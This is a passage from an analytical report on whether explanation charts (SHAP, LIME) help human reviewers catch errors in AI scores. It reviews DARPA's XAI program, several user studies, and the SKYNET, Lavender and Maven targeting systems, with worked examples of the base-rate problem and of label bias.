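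Turek's slides state these conclusions briefly and give no effect sizes. The only evaluation report the slides cite for these conclusions dates from May 2019, before two of the program's three major evaluations. The conclusions help in deciding what to test, but an army cannot use them to estimate how many wrong scores a reviewer would catch with a chart.

### What DARPA dropped and what it left behind

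Gunning planned in 2016 for the teams to spend the second phase on common test problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory, but DARPA abandoned the plan. In a 2021 retrospective in Applied AI Letters, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues explain that exploring many approaches in many fields seemed more valuable. Because the teams were then free to study problems that suited their methods, DARPA could not compare the methods on the same task. The program's results therefore don't show whether an analyst sorting false alarms would do better with bars, examples or written reasons.

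It also left the developers to test their own explanations. For the final year, the laboratory's evaluators, led by the cognitive engineer Eric Vorm, built a scoring system that rated the design of each user study, such as its task, participants and analysis. The scores were a useful check on the quality of the research, but they did not independently test whether the explanations worked.

The psychology team had a more ambitious task that also failed. DARPA wanted a computational model of explanation that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. Its predictions were to be checked against the results of the user studies. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. Without such a computational model, a designer still has to test a new chart on people to find out whether it helps reviewers.

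The program's results also cast doubt on one of its starting assumptions, that explainability reduces accuracy. The retrospective reports evidence that explainability can improve accuracy, since training a system to explain itself may help it learn better features. Turek describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that checked whether an image classifier's evidence for a decision resembled the evidence it had used in training. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. An army should thus be wary of a supplier who says that accuracy requires an opaque classifier.

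DARPA gathered the program's code, papers and reports in a public collection called the XAI Toolkit. These are separate research products, not a finished system that an army could use to explain a targeting score.

Gunning and Aha list no first-phase test problem that involved rating a person as a likely member of a group, and Turek's later overview gives no such example. The closest is a project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which a system classified chest X-rays by whether the patient had a collapsed lung. It explained each decision by showing similar X-rays from its training data. In a user study, radiologists could predict the classifier's output better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

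## Experiments with people who review AI scores and recommendations

Those radiologists had learned to predict the classifier, but a reviewer has to notice when it is wrong. In the experiments closest to that job, participants see a classifier's alerts and try to separate the correct ones from the false alarms. The civilian experiments of this kind, dating from 2019 to 2024, are old for this field, but they tested SHAP and LIME, which suppliers can still use to draw contribution charts.

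### Students checking alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates in a machine learning course to judge whether a random forest's predictions about people in American census data were right. The forest used five features and had predicted that every person in the test earned more than $50,000 a year. The students always saw the person's features, the forest's score for that person and its average score, and for some cases they also saw a SHAP chart.

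Each student judged ten people twice, first without the chart and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without it and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because a small experiment can miss a real effect, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.74 without charts and 4.81 with them.

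The chart was unlikely to help in this design. Weerts and colleagues had hoped that SHAP would point people to important facts they might otherwise overlook, but few people would overlook much in a list of five. Students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. A second experiment avoided this problem by showing the same case to one group with the chart and to another group without it. Across both experiments, with 159 participants in total, the researchers found no significant improvement in performance.

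The students also wrote reports in small groups on how they had decided, which are more informative than the averages. They relied mainly on the person's features and then on the model's score. They took a sensible-looking chart as evidence that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the score in their heads when a bar looked wrong. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, the same oddity as in SHAP's own demonstration, and concluded that the score should have been higher.

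Both habits would be risky with a targeting score. A sensible-looking chart is no evidence that a man is a militia member, because a shopkeeper with the same records would get the same chart. Subtracting a suspicious bar's value from the score can give the wrong result if features have joint effects in the classifier.

### Three fraud analysts and two conclusions

Professionals might benefit more from a chart than students do. In 2021 Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with three fraud analysts who review card payments for a large online merchant, and reported that the explanations significantly improved the analysts' accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues found no benefit in a modified version of the experiment, published in 2024 as *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Both papers used the same merchant, model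 and three analysts, and Jesus was an author of both.

The merchant's random forest gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts review the ones in between. Reviewers of targeting scores, by contrast, see mainly the highest scores. Jesus and colleagues had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true rate of 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues also let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and raised the number of purchases to 500 per condition. They added two conditions with sham explanations, one that named features at random and one that named useless details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

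The most important change was to the measure of success. Jesus and colleagues had counted correct decisions, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the money lost through wrong ones, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the price of the purchase, since the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. They put the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the price, because half of these customers find another way to pay and only one in ten leaves for good. A missed fraud therefore counts almost four times as much as a wrongly blocked purchase of the same value.

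| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest purchases blocked | Money lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Records and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP chart | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter chart | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME chart | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
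| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

TreeInterpreter is the Saabas method, which follows one path down each decision tree. The first two rows show how much the choice of measure matters. Adding the score raised accuracy by almost six points, but the analysts caught no more fraud than before. The gain came mostly from blocking fewer honest customers, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud, so the monetary loss fell too little to rule out chance. The contrast is greater for LIME, which had the highest accuracy in the table and also the greatest loss.

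The choice of measure does not explain the whole disagreement, though. Amarasinghe and colleagues also compared each explanation with the score alone on accuracy, the measure Jesus and colleagues used, and found no significant difference. The artificial share of fraud does not explain the disagreement by arithmetic alone, because at the rates in the table, an even mix of fraudulent and honest purchases would have given an accuracy of about 69% with the score alone and 65% with LIME. The analysts may have worked differently when half of the purchases were fraudulent or when they could not pass on the hard cases. The earlier result may also have been partly luck.

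Chance could also have affected the later result. About 75 of the 500 purchases in each condition were fraudulent, so the fall in frauds caught from 49% to 38% with TreeSHAP amounts to about eight purchases. A modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the sham explanations last, and the analysts approved more purchases as time went on.

Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP charts and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter charts than with the score alone. These times include ten minutes for each purchase passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on slightly more purchases with TreeSHAP, which accounts for about six of its 16 seconds.

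The real explanations nevertheless raised the share of decisions about which analysts were sure by more than ten percentage points, and analysts rated the available information more highly. Both measures fell again with the sham explanations, so the analysts could tell that these were poor, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones. An army would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the charts prevent mistakes by asking its reviewers whether they like them. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted a model's output with explanations did not indicate how much the explanations would help with a real task. This weakens the case for prediction tests like those in DARPA's program.

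The fraud analysts said it would help to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to be rearranged based on the explanations, with the relevant records first.

### Choosing what to count

Accuracy would be an even worse measure for targeting than for fraud. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 90 are members of the armed group and ten are civilians. A reviewer who approves everyone without reading anything is right 90% of the time and exposes all ten civilians to attack. A reviewer who rejects eight of the civilians, but also 12 of the members, is less accurate, at 86%, but exposes only two civilians.

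An experiment should therefore report wrongly approved civilians and wrongly rejected members separately. Combining them requires someone to decide how many missed members are worth one dead civilian, as the merchant's analysts helped decide how much a missed fraud costs. The people who design the display should not set that ratio.

The comparison group also matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a 2018 study in which anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. The study had no group that saw the predictions alone, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement. A supplier could truthfully report that reviewers do better with its scores and charts than with raw intelligence, even if the charts don't help or make their judgments slightly worse.

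### Why people accept wrong answers

None of these results shows whether a chart makes people more likely to accept a wrong output, which researchers call overreliance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied this by having 26 people think aloud while they worked with an AI to predict incomes from tabular data and classify short biographies. People sometimes saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction, and at other times saw two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

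The feature contributions did not improve people's decisions compared with working without AI, and they increased overreliance. The similar cases reduced overreliance, and people who used them did better than either people or the AI alone. The experiment had only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, so these results are suggestive at best. But Chen and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people who saw feature-based explanations accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw only the predictions. The advantage of similar cases is less certain, since another study they cite found these less helpful than feature contributions.

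The recordings help to explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues found that people overrode the AI when they already had a firm opinion about the answer, when they knew something about a feature that discredited the AI's reasoning, or when they recognised a case that an AI was likely to get wrong. A contribution chart is most useful to someone who knows something about the features. If the chart shows a tall bar for visits to a watched market, a reviewer who knows that the whole town shops there can object, while one who has never heard of the market learns only that the visits raised the score.

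The chart cannot supply that knowledge, because it shows how the classifier uses a feature, not how people should use it. A similar past case can supply some of it. If the system had rated the two residents most like Christo as militia members, but one was actually a baker, the reviewer would learn that people with such records can be innocent. This works only if somebody has established what both residents really were. An army's list of supposed members may not contain the right answers, as an income survey does.

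Effort is another factor. Chen and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. On this account, an explanation can reduce overreliance if checking it is less trouble than the mistake it might prevent. This fits DARPA's cooking-video experiment, where real explanations reduced errors and people could check them with a click.

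Contribution charts are seldom that easy to check. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the phone records contain six calls to members, if the bar links to them. Finding out whether the calls were about rockets or bread may take days. Checking that the calls added 35 points requires rerunning the classifier, which takes a computer an instant, but a reviewer can do this only if the display has a button for it. The fraud analysts wanted explanations that showed them the relevant records, which would make the first of these checks faster.

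Designers can also force people to make the effort, for example by slowing them down. Chen and colleagues report that this has helped people judge better when to rely on an AI, but that they disliked it. A unit under pressure to approve targets quickly would have a strong incentive to switch off such a feature.

Experienced people seem to defer less to algorithms, though they are not always better at using explanations. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, junior child welfare workers kept closer to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior ones investigated further themselves. Hood (2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were easier to explain, even though self-described experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. This is more encouraging than the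 fraud study, but the recommendations were about user interface settings, not about whether an accusation was true.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The experiments closest to the military setting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. Its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* by the security specialist Schneier (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a decision-support system that an army uses for targeting. The researchers found what they call algorithmic aversion, the reverse of the widespread fear that people will defer to such systems.

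*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results of this work, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

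The result is good evidence against the common fear that officers will trust a recommendation more because a computer made it, but it is much weaker evidence about overreliance. Suppose participants approved 80% of the strikes that officers recommended and 70% of those that the system recommended. They would be averse to the algorithm by this measure, but if the system was wrong in half of the cases, they would still have approved many strikes on the wrong people. An experiment can measure overreliance only if some of the recommendations are wrong and the researchers know which.

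Both the abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report willingness to approve, and neither mentions a measure of whether participants approved the right strikes. The added information may have helped people see that the system's recommendations were as good as the officers' and that their earlier reluctance was a mistake, or it may equally have reassured them about recommendations they were right to doubt. The abstract says that explainable features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which favours the first reading, but more thought does not always lead to better decisions, as the students with two displays in DARPA's war game showed.

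The kind of information participants saw also matters. The abstract refers to "explainable AI" features and Shereshevsky to more detailed information, but neither mentions weights or shares of a score. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes the second experiment's scenarios as containing "three points of source data". If that is accurate, participants saw items of evidence and not a contribution chart. The two are easy to confuse because a chart also names its sources. But someone who has never heard of the classifier can judge an intercepted message on its own merits, whereas a bar of 35 points beside "phone contact" shows how heavily the classifier counted the contact but not what was said on the phone.

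*Black Box Warfare* therefore supports showing reviewers the evidence more than it supports showing them a contribution chart. A supplier could still cite it in favour of a chart, since both kinds of display are called explainable AI. A supplier whose customer wanted more targets would also see the increase in approvals as a success, whether or not the additional targets were lawful.

Even reviewers who are strongly reluctant to approve an AI system's targets may do little to limit the number of attacks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and a system that finds fifty in a day. If reviewers approved 80% of the human process's targets but only 40% of the system's, they would still approve about 7,300 of the system's targets a year, compared with 80 from the human process.

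### West Point cadets and wrong advice

An experiment at the United States Military Academy did measure correctness, though it did not include feature attributions. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets in May 2025 on whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets had a guide to three identifying features: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They had ten or seven seconds to view each picture, in which the aircraft was partly hidden. After a cadet answered, a human analyst or an AI offered advice, and the cadet could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

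The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against the guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

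Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

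The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received advice from the AI (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions out of nine). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

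Ignoring a machine's output can be fatal. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A reviewer who distrusts a low targeting score and approves an attack anyway makes the same kind of mistake. Studies that measure only how readily people approve high scores would not detect it.

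Unlike the Israeli participants, the cadets treated human and machine advice similarly, but they responded to claims about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the matched public group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would often be sensible. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the label carried no information. If officers respond to claims about testing, a false claim from a supplier could mislead the very reviewers who were trained to look for such claims.

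The two military studies are hard to combine because their tasks differ so much. A cadet can see from the tail of the aircraft that the adviser is wrong, but an officer who reads that a man is probably a militia member can check this only against reports from other people and programs. The cadets' low error rate may therefore depend on having a picture to check, which a reviewer of targeting scores lacks.

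The Australian Army Research Centre has published an experiment with a similar result. Participants in realistic simulations had to decide whether to shoot, and the article reports that information from an AI made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers think this is because people trusted what they could see for themselves. They warn against concluding that such tools would have no effect in combat, and this warning applies especially to intelligence work, where nobody sees the suspect.

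### What happens on the thousandth case

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description by the three researchers behind *Black Box Warfare*, calls their method an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. Such surveys are good at isolating a cause. If two groups of officers read the same case and only the named source differs, the source explains any difference in approvals. However, the officers answer as study participants, without the time pressure of a real operation or a commander waiting for their decision.

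Repetition may matter more than speed. Kahn and colleagues gave cadets only seven or ten seconds, but each cadet judged just ten aircraft and finished the survey in about 12 minutes. A reviewer may face dozens of names a shift, day after day. Someone who studies the first chart carefully may have learned by the thousandth which colour usually means yes. Press accounts describe this kind of work in Gaza, with some reviews taking as little as 20 seconds. A survey that shows each officer a few unfamiliar scenarios cannot reproduce it.

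People also make more errors of overreliance with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. At West Point the advice was wrong half the time, and in the easier rounds an attentive cadet could notice the errors. Reviewers would have far more reason to relax with a targeting system that was right nine times in ten, so the cadets' rate of 8.3% may be too optimistic for such a system.

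Orders can completely override individual caution. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the procedures and not from anybody's bias. A survey that asks officers for their personal judgement cannot detect these mistakes or the effects of a quota.

The fraud analysts could take longer over a purchase when they had an explanation to read, but a reviewer with a fixed three minutes must take that time from something else, most likely from reading the underlying records. A chart is worth reading if it takes ten seconds and directs the reviewer to the one call they should listen to. But a reviewer who reads the chart instead of the records is more likely to miss a mistake in them.

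An army could test this on its own staff, using old cases in which later investigation established who the person was. One group of reviewers would see only the records, and a second would see the records and the score. A third would also see a correct contribution chart, and a fourth would instead see a plausible chart with the wrong bars. All of them would work full shifts at the usual pace, with as many false alarms as the system produces in practice. The fourth group is essential because if it approved the same people as the third, the reviewers could not have been using the bars to find mistakes.

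## What is known of targeting systems that score people

Armies rarely release the records needed for such a test, so outsiders learn about systems in use from leaks, journalism and brief official statements. The most detailed primary document is *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012 that The Intercept published.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

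SKYNET searched Pakistani mobile phone records for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA started with seven phones it attributed to known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million. It described each phone with 80 features. One measure, the number of different cell towers a phone had used, showed that couriers travelled more than the typical user. The pattern could also include frequent changes of handset and receiving calls without making any, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The program did not follow chains of calls from the known couriers, so a phone could score high even if its owner had never been in touch with one.

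To test the program, the NSA left out one of the seven phones, trained a classifier on the other six and on 100,000 random phones, and checked whether the classifier could find the missing one. It repeated this for each of the seven and assumed that the owners of the random phones were all innocent. The first classifier measured how close a phone was to the couriers' average. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the other phones. A random forest flagged only 0.18% at the same miss rate, and adding more training phones cut this to 0.008%.

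These rates look tiny, but their meaning depends on how many couriers there are to find:

share of flagged phones that belong to couriers = couriers found / (couriers found + false alarms)

The slides do not estimate the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the table tries two invented figures and assumes that the program finds half of them:

| | First random forest | With extra training phones |
|---|---|---|
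| False alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False alarms among 100,000 test phones | 180 | 8 |
| False alarms among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers' share of flagged phones, if there are 1,000 couriers | 0.5% | 10% |
| Couriers' share of flagged phones, if there are 100 couriers | 0.05% | 1% |

Even with the better classifier, there would have to be 8,800 couriers in Pakistan for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. When nearly everybody is innocent, even a small error rate among the innocent can produce more false alarms than hits, which is known as the base-rate problem.

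The rates are uncertain. The figure of 4,400 is extrapolated from eight phones, and the miss rate is based on seven. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted in Popular Science, objected that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The NSA did hold back each courier's phone from training, but the slides don't show that it used different random phones for training and for counting false alarms. If it used the same ones, the real rate of false alarms would be higher than reported, because a random forest seldom gives a high score to a phone that was labeled innocent in its training data.

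However, the NSA did not necessarily act on everyone above the threshold. The slides focus on the 500 highest-scoring phones, of which 21 were already "tasked", or selected for surveillance. A random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one tasked phone. The ranking was much better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA, but this doesn't show that their owners were couriers. Some of the 21 may also have been among the extra training phones. By another measure in the slides, which rewards placing a known courier near the top of the list, the extra phones made the results slightly worse.

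According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those carried to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. The slides list him as working for Al Jazeera and as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He has denied belonging to either group. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel around the country much as their couriers do.

The slides mention no strikes resulting from SKYNET's scores. Popular Science points out that outsiders don't know what the NSA did with the results, or whether it later improved or dropped the program.

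TreeSHAP did not exist in 2012, but it suits random forests like SKYNET's. A faithful TreeSHAP chart for Zaidan's phone would probably have started at the average score of Pakistani phones and shown tall bars for cell towers and trips between cities. The chart would have been of some use, because an analyst who knew that Zaidan was a journalist could have objected that journalists travel too.

The chart of Zaidan's score could not have shown the base rate of couriers. If the number of couriers in Pakistan fell from 1,000 to 100 while the classifier and the other phones stayed the same, his record, score and chart would not change. But the chance that a flagged phone belonged to a courier would drop from about 10% to 1%.

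The chart also could not have shown how few couriers the classifier had learned from, because a bar for travel can be equally long whether the forest was trained on seven couriers or seven thousand. The NSA's test already required training the forest seven times, each time without one courier, and an engineer might have detected the problem by comparing the charts that these forests produced for the same phone. If removing one courier had greatly changed the bars, the reasons for the score would have depended on a single person's habits.

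### Lavender

Most of what is known about Lavender, the Israeli system for rating residents of Gaza, comes from journalism and inferences from related documents. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. They said the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

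One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 1,850 hours at three minutes each. The officers also told Abraham that the system was known to make what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military, by contrast, describes its software as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to Human Rights Watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites an official statement that analysts verify whether targets meet the criteria of international law and internal directives. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

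The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that uses conversations with 24 unnamed Israeli military and intelligence whistleblowers (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). The army objected that some of them were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026). In Mena-Watch's *»NAZA« widerlegt* (2026), a military source denies that algorithms are the basis for attacks and describes a multi-stage approval process.

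Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not wholly independent confirmation of the 2024 report. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, adds some separate support, since its author's own sources confirmed that the army had used Lavender widely in Gaza. The descriptions of the software are compatible, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also produce a score. The main disagreement is about the review, but an approval process can have several stages on paper while each person in it spends only seconds on a name.

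Under the procedure that Abraham's sources describe, a contribution chart would have made little difference, because an officer who checks only a target's sex would not use a bar showing how phone records affected the score. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues more generally that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. The article is an opinion piece that accuses Israel of genocide, but this point does not depend on that charge.

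Technical information comes mainly from two Israeli officers. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for when engineers have examples of one class but no confirmed examples of the other. Here the military has a list of suspected members, but everyone else's status is unknown.

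In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe a score from 1 to 100 for every person in Gaza. They mention phone locations, video surveillance, payments and family relations among the data available to Israel. Human Rights Watch adds that officers reportedly set the threshold above which a person can become a target.

Published accounts of Lavender's features are less certain. Human Rights Watch takes its list from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, about a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. The list includes a person's social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address. The book shows what an influential officer thought such a machine could use, but nobody without access to Lavender can confirm that it uses the same features.

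### How errors in the labels reach the chart

A classifier trained in this way learns who is on the army's list, which is not the same as who is a member. If the list contains only real members, the two are related as follows for people with any given set of features:

share on the list = share who are members × share of those members on the list

Positive-unlabelled methods often assume that all kinds of members are equally likely to be on the list of known members. In any group, the share of people on the list is then proportional to the share who are members, so the classifier can rank people correctly even if the list is short. But an army finds the members whose behaviour its surveillance is good at detecting, not a random sample.

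Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom are members of an armed group. One resident in ten often changes phones, and members do so no more than anyone else. The army has found every member who often changes phones, because it looks for that behaviour, but only one in nine of the others:

| | Often change phones | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Members | 100 | 900 |
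| Members on the army's list | 100 | 100 |
| Share of residents who are members | 1% | 1% |
| Share of residents on the list | 1% | 0.11% |

In this town, changing phones is not evidence of membership. The list contains no wrong names, yet a classifier that learns to recognise people on it gives residents who often change phones a score nine times as high as other residents. On a contribution chart comparing the two groups, the bar for changing phones is 2.2 units of log-odds. The bar is faithful because the classifier does use the feature this way.

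Wrong names on the list can make the error worse. If the list also includes 300 civilians who changed phones after fleeing bombing, 4% of the residents who often change phones are on it, and the bar grows to 3.6 units. A deletion test would still confirm the bar, since removing the feature lowers the score by exactly 3.6 units. The test only compares the chart with the classifier, so it doesn't detect errors in the classifier's training data.

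Human Rights Watch describes one way the wrong names might enter a real list. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to or identifying with such groups. If engineers used definitions this broad to train Lavender, its scores would carry that bias. Human Rights Watch raises this as a risk and does not claim to have seen the training data.

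The SKYNET slides, also available from the ACLU, show how the NSA selected its extra training phones. Staff searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", removed numbers that did not belong to mobile phones, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A report that mentions couriers may also contain phone numbers of people who are not couriers. Selecting phones partly by travel also makes travel a better predictor of the label, even if it is no better at predicting who is a courier. If a breakdown attributes much of a score to travel, part of that attribution could therefore reflect how staff chose the training phones.

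The same problem affects measurements of accuracy. If the army counts an error only when a person falls outside its own definition of a militant, an overly broad definition lowers the error rate. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who checked the cases and what they counted as a mistake. Finding errors in the labels requires testing the system on people whose real status was established independently of the list and the score.

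### Maven and the search for a chart in the field

The Maven Smart System, which the American military used to help select targets in the 2026 war with Iran, works differently from SKYNET and Lavender. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map-based display that combined 179 sources of data in 2024. Image-recognition programs find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can then select a target, compare available weapons in the area by distance and time to strike, and order an attack.

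Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also have the system list targets in categories such as radar stations, missile batteries and senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Senior commanders are people, but ranking them by importance does not estimate whether they belong to an armed group. Neither account describes a score that estimates membership. An attribution for a yellow box around a vehicle would usually be a heatmap of the pixels, not a chart with bars for phone records and social media.

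Much of the information in such a display comes from older databases, which can be wrong. After an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the New York Times reported that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) discusses this finding. An attribution could have shown how much a program relied on the old record, but not that the building had since become a school.

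None of these accounts of SKYNET, Lavender and Maven mentions a SHAP-type chart or any other breakdown of a person's score into contributing factors. This is weak evidence that the systems lack them, because armies keep their displays secret and journalists may not think to ask. But anyone who claims that contribution charts already help reviewers in the field would need to identify a system that shows them.

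Human Rights Watch goes further and states that machine-learning systems, by design, do not show how they generate their outputs. This is not true of models as simple as Rudin's three if-then rules, but it may be true in practice for an officer who sees only a name and a score.

### Whether targeting needs explainable AI

Sullivan's article for the Lieber Institute argues that the law of war already depends on explanations. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. To decide whether a civilian has lost protection by taking part in the fighting, a commander must make an honest judgment based on the available facts. Sullivan considers it difficult to make that judgment, or to verify a target, without knowing what information led to the system's recommendation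 and how the system weighed it.

Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is also a problem, because the advantage depends on changing plans and circumstances. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a program balances the two in a way nobody can inspect, the commander cannot tell what judgment its output already contains. Human Rights Watch is also concerned about opacity and warns that states may start to substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment.

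Sullivan's requirement covers both what information led to a recommendation and how the classifier weighed it. A reviewer learns the first by reading the messages and watching the recordings, and *Black Box Warfare*, the experiment with Israeli personnel, seems to have supplied details of this kind. A contribution chart helps only with the second. It summarizes the weighing imperfectly, and the commander must still judge whether the information is good evidence.

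Policy has nevertheless moved away from explainability, in Sullivan's view. NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. A political declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023 does not mention it, and asks instead for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan considers this inadequate because it covers what goes into a model and not the model itself. For SKYNET, though, what went into the model mattered more. An auditor would have found the seven phones and the keyword search in the documentation, but not in even a perfect explanation of Zaidan's score.

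Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but doubts that they help the people who use those systems in combat. These users need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail. Wood compares them to the handler of a military dog. An animal psychologist may better understand why dogs behave as they do, but the handler has trained with this particular dog and can better predict what it will do.

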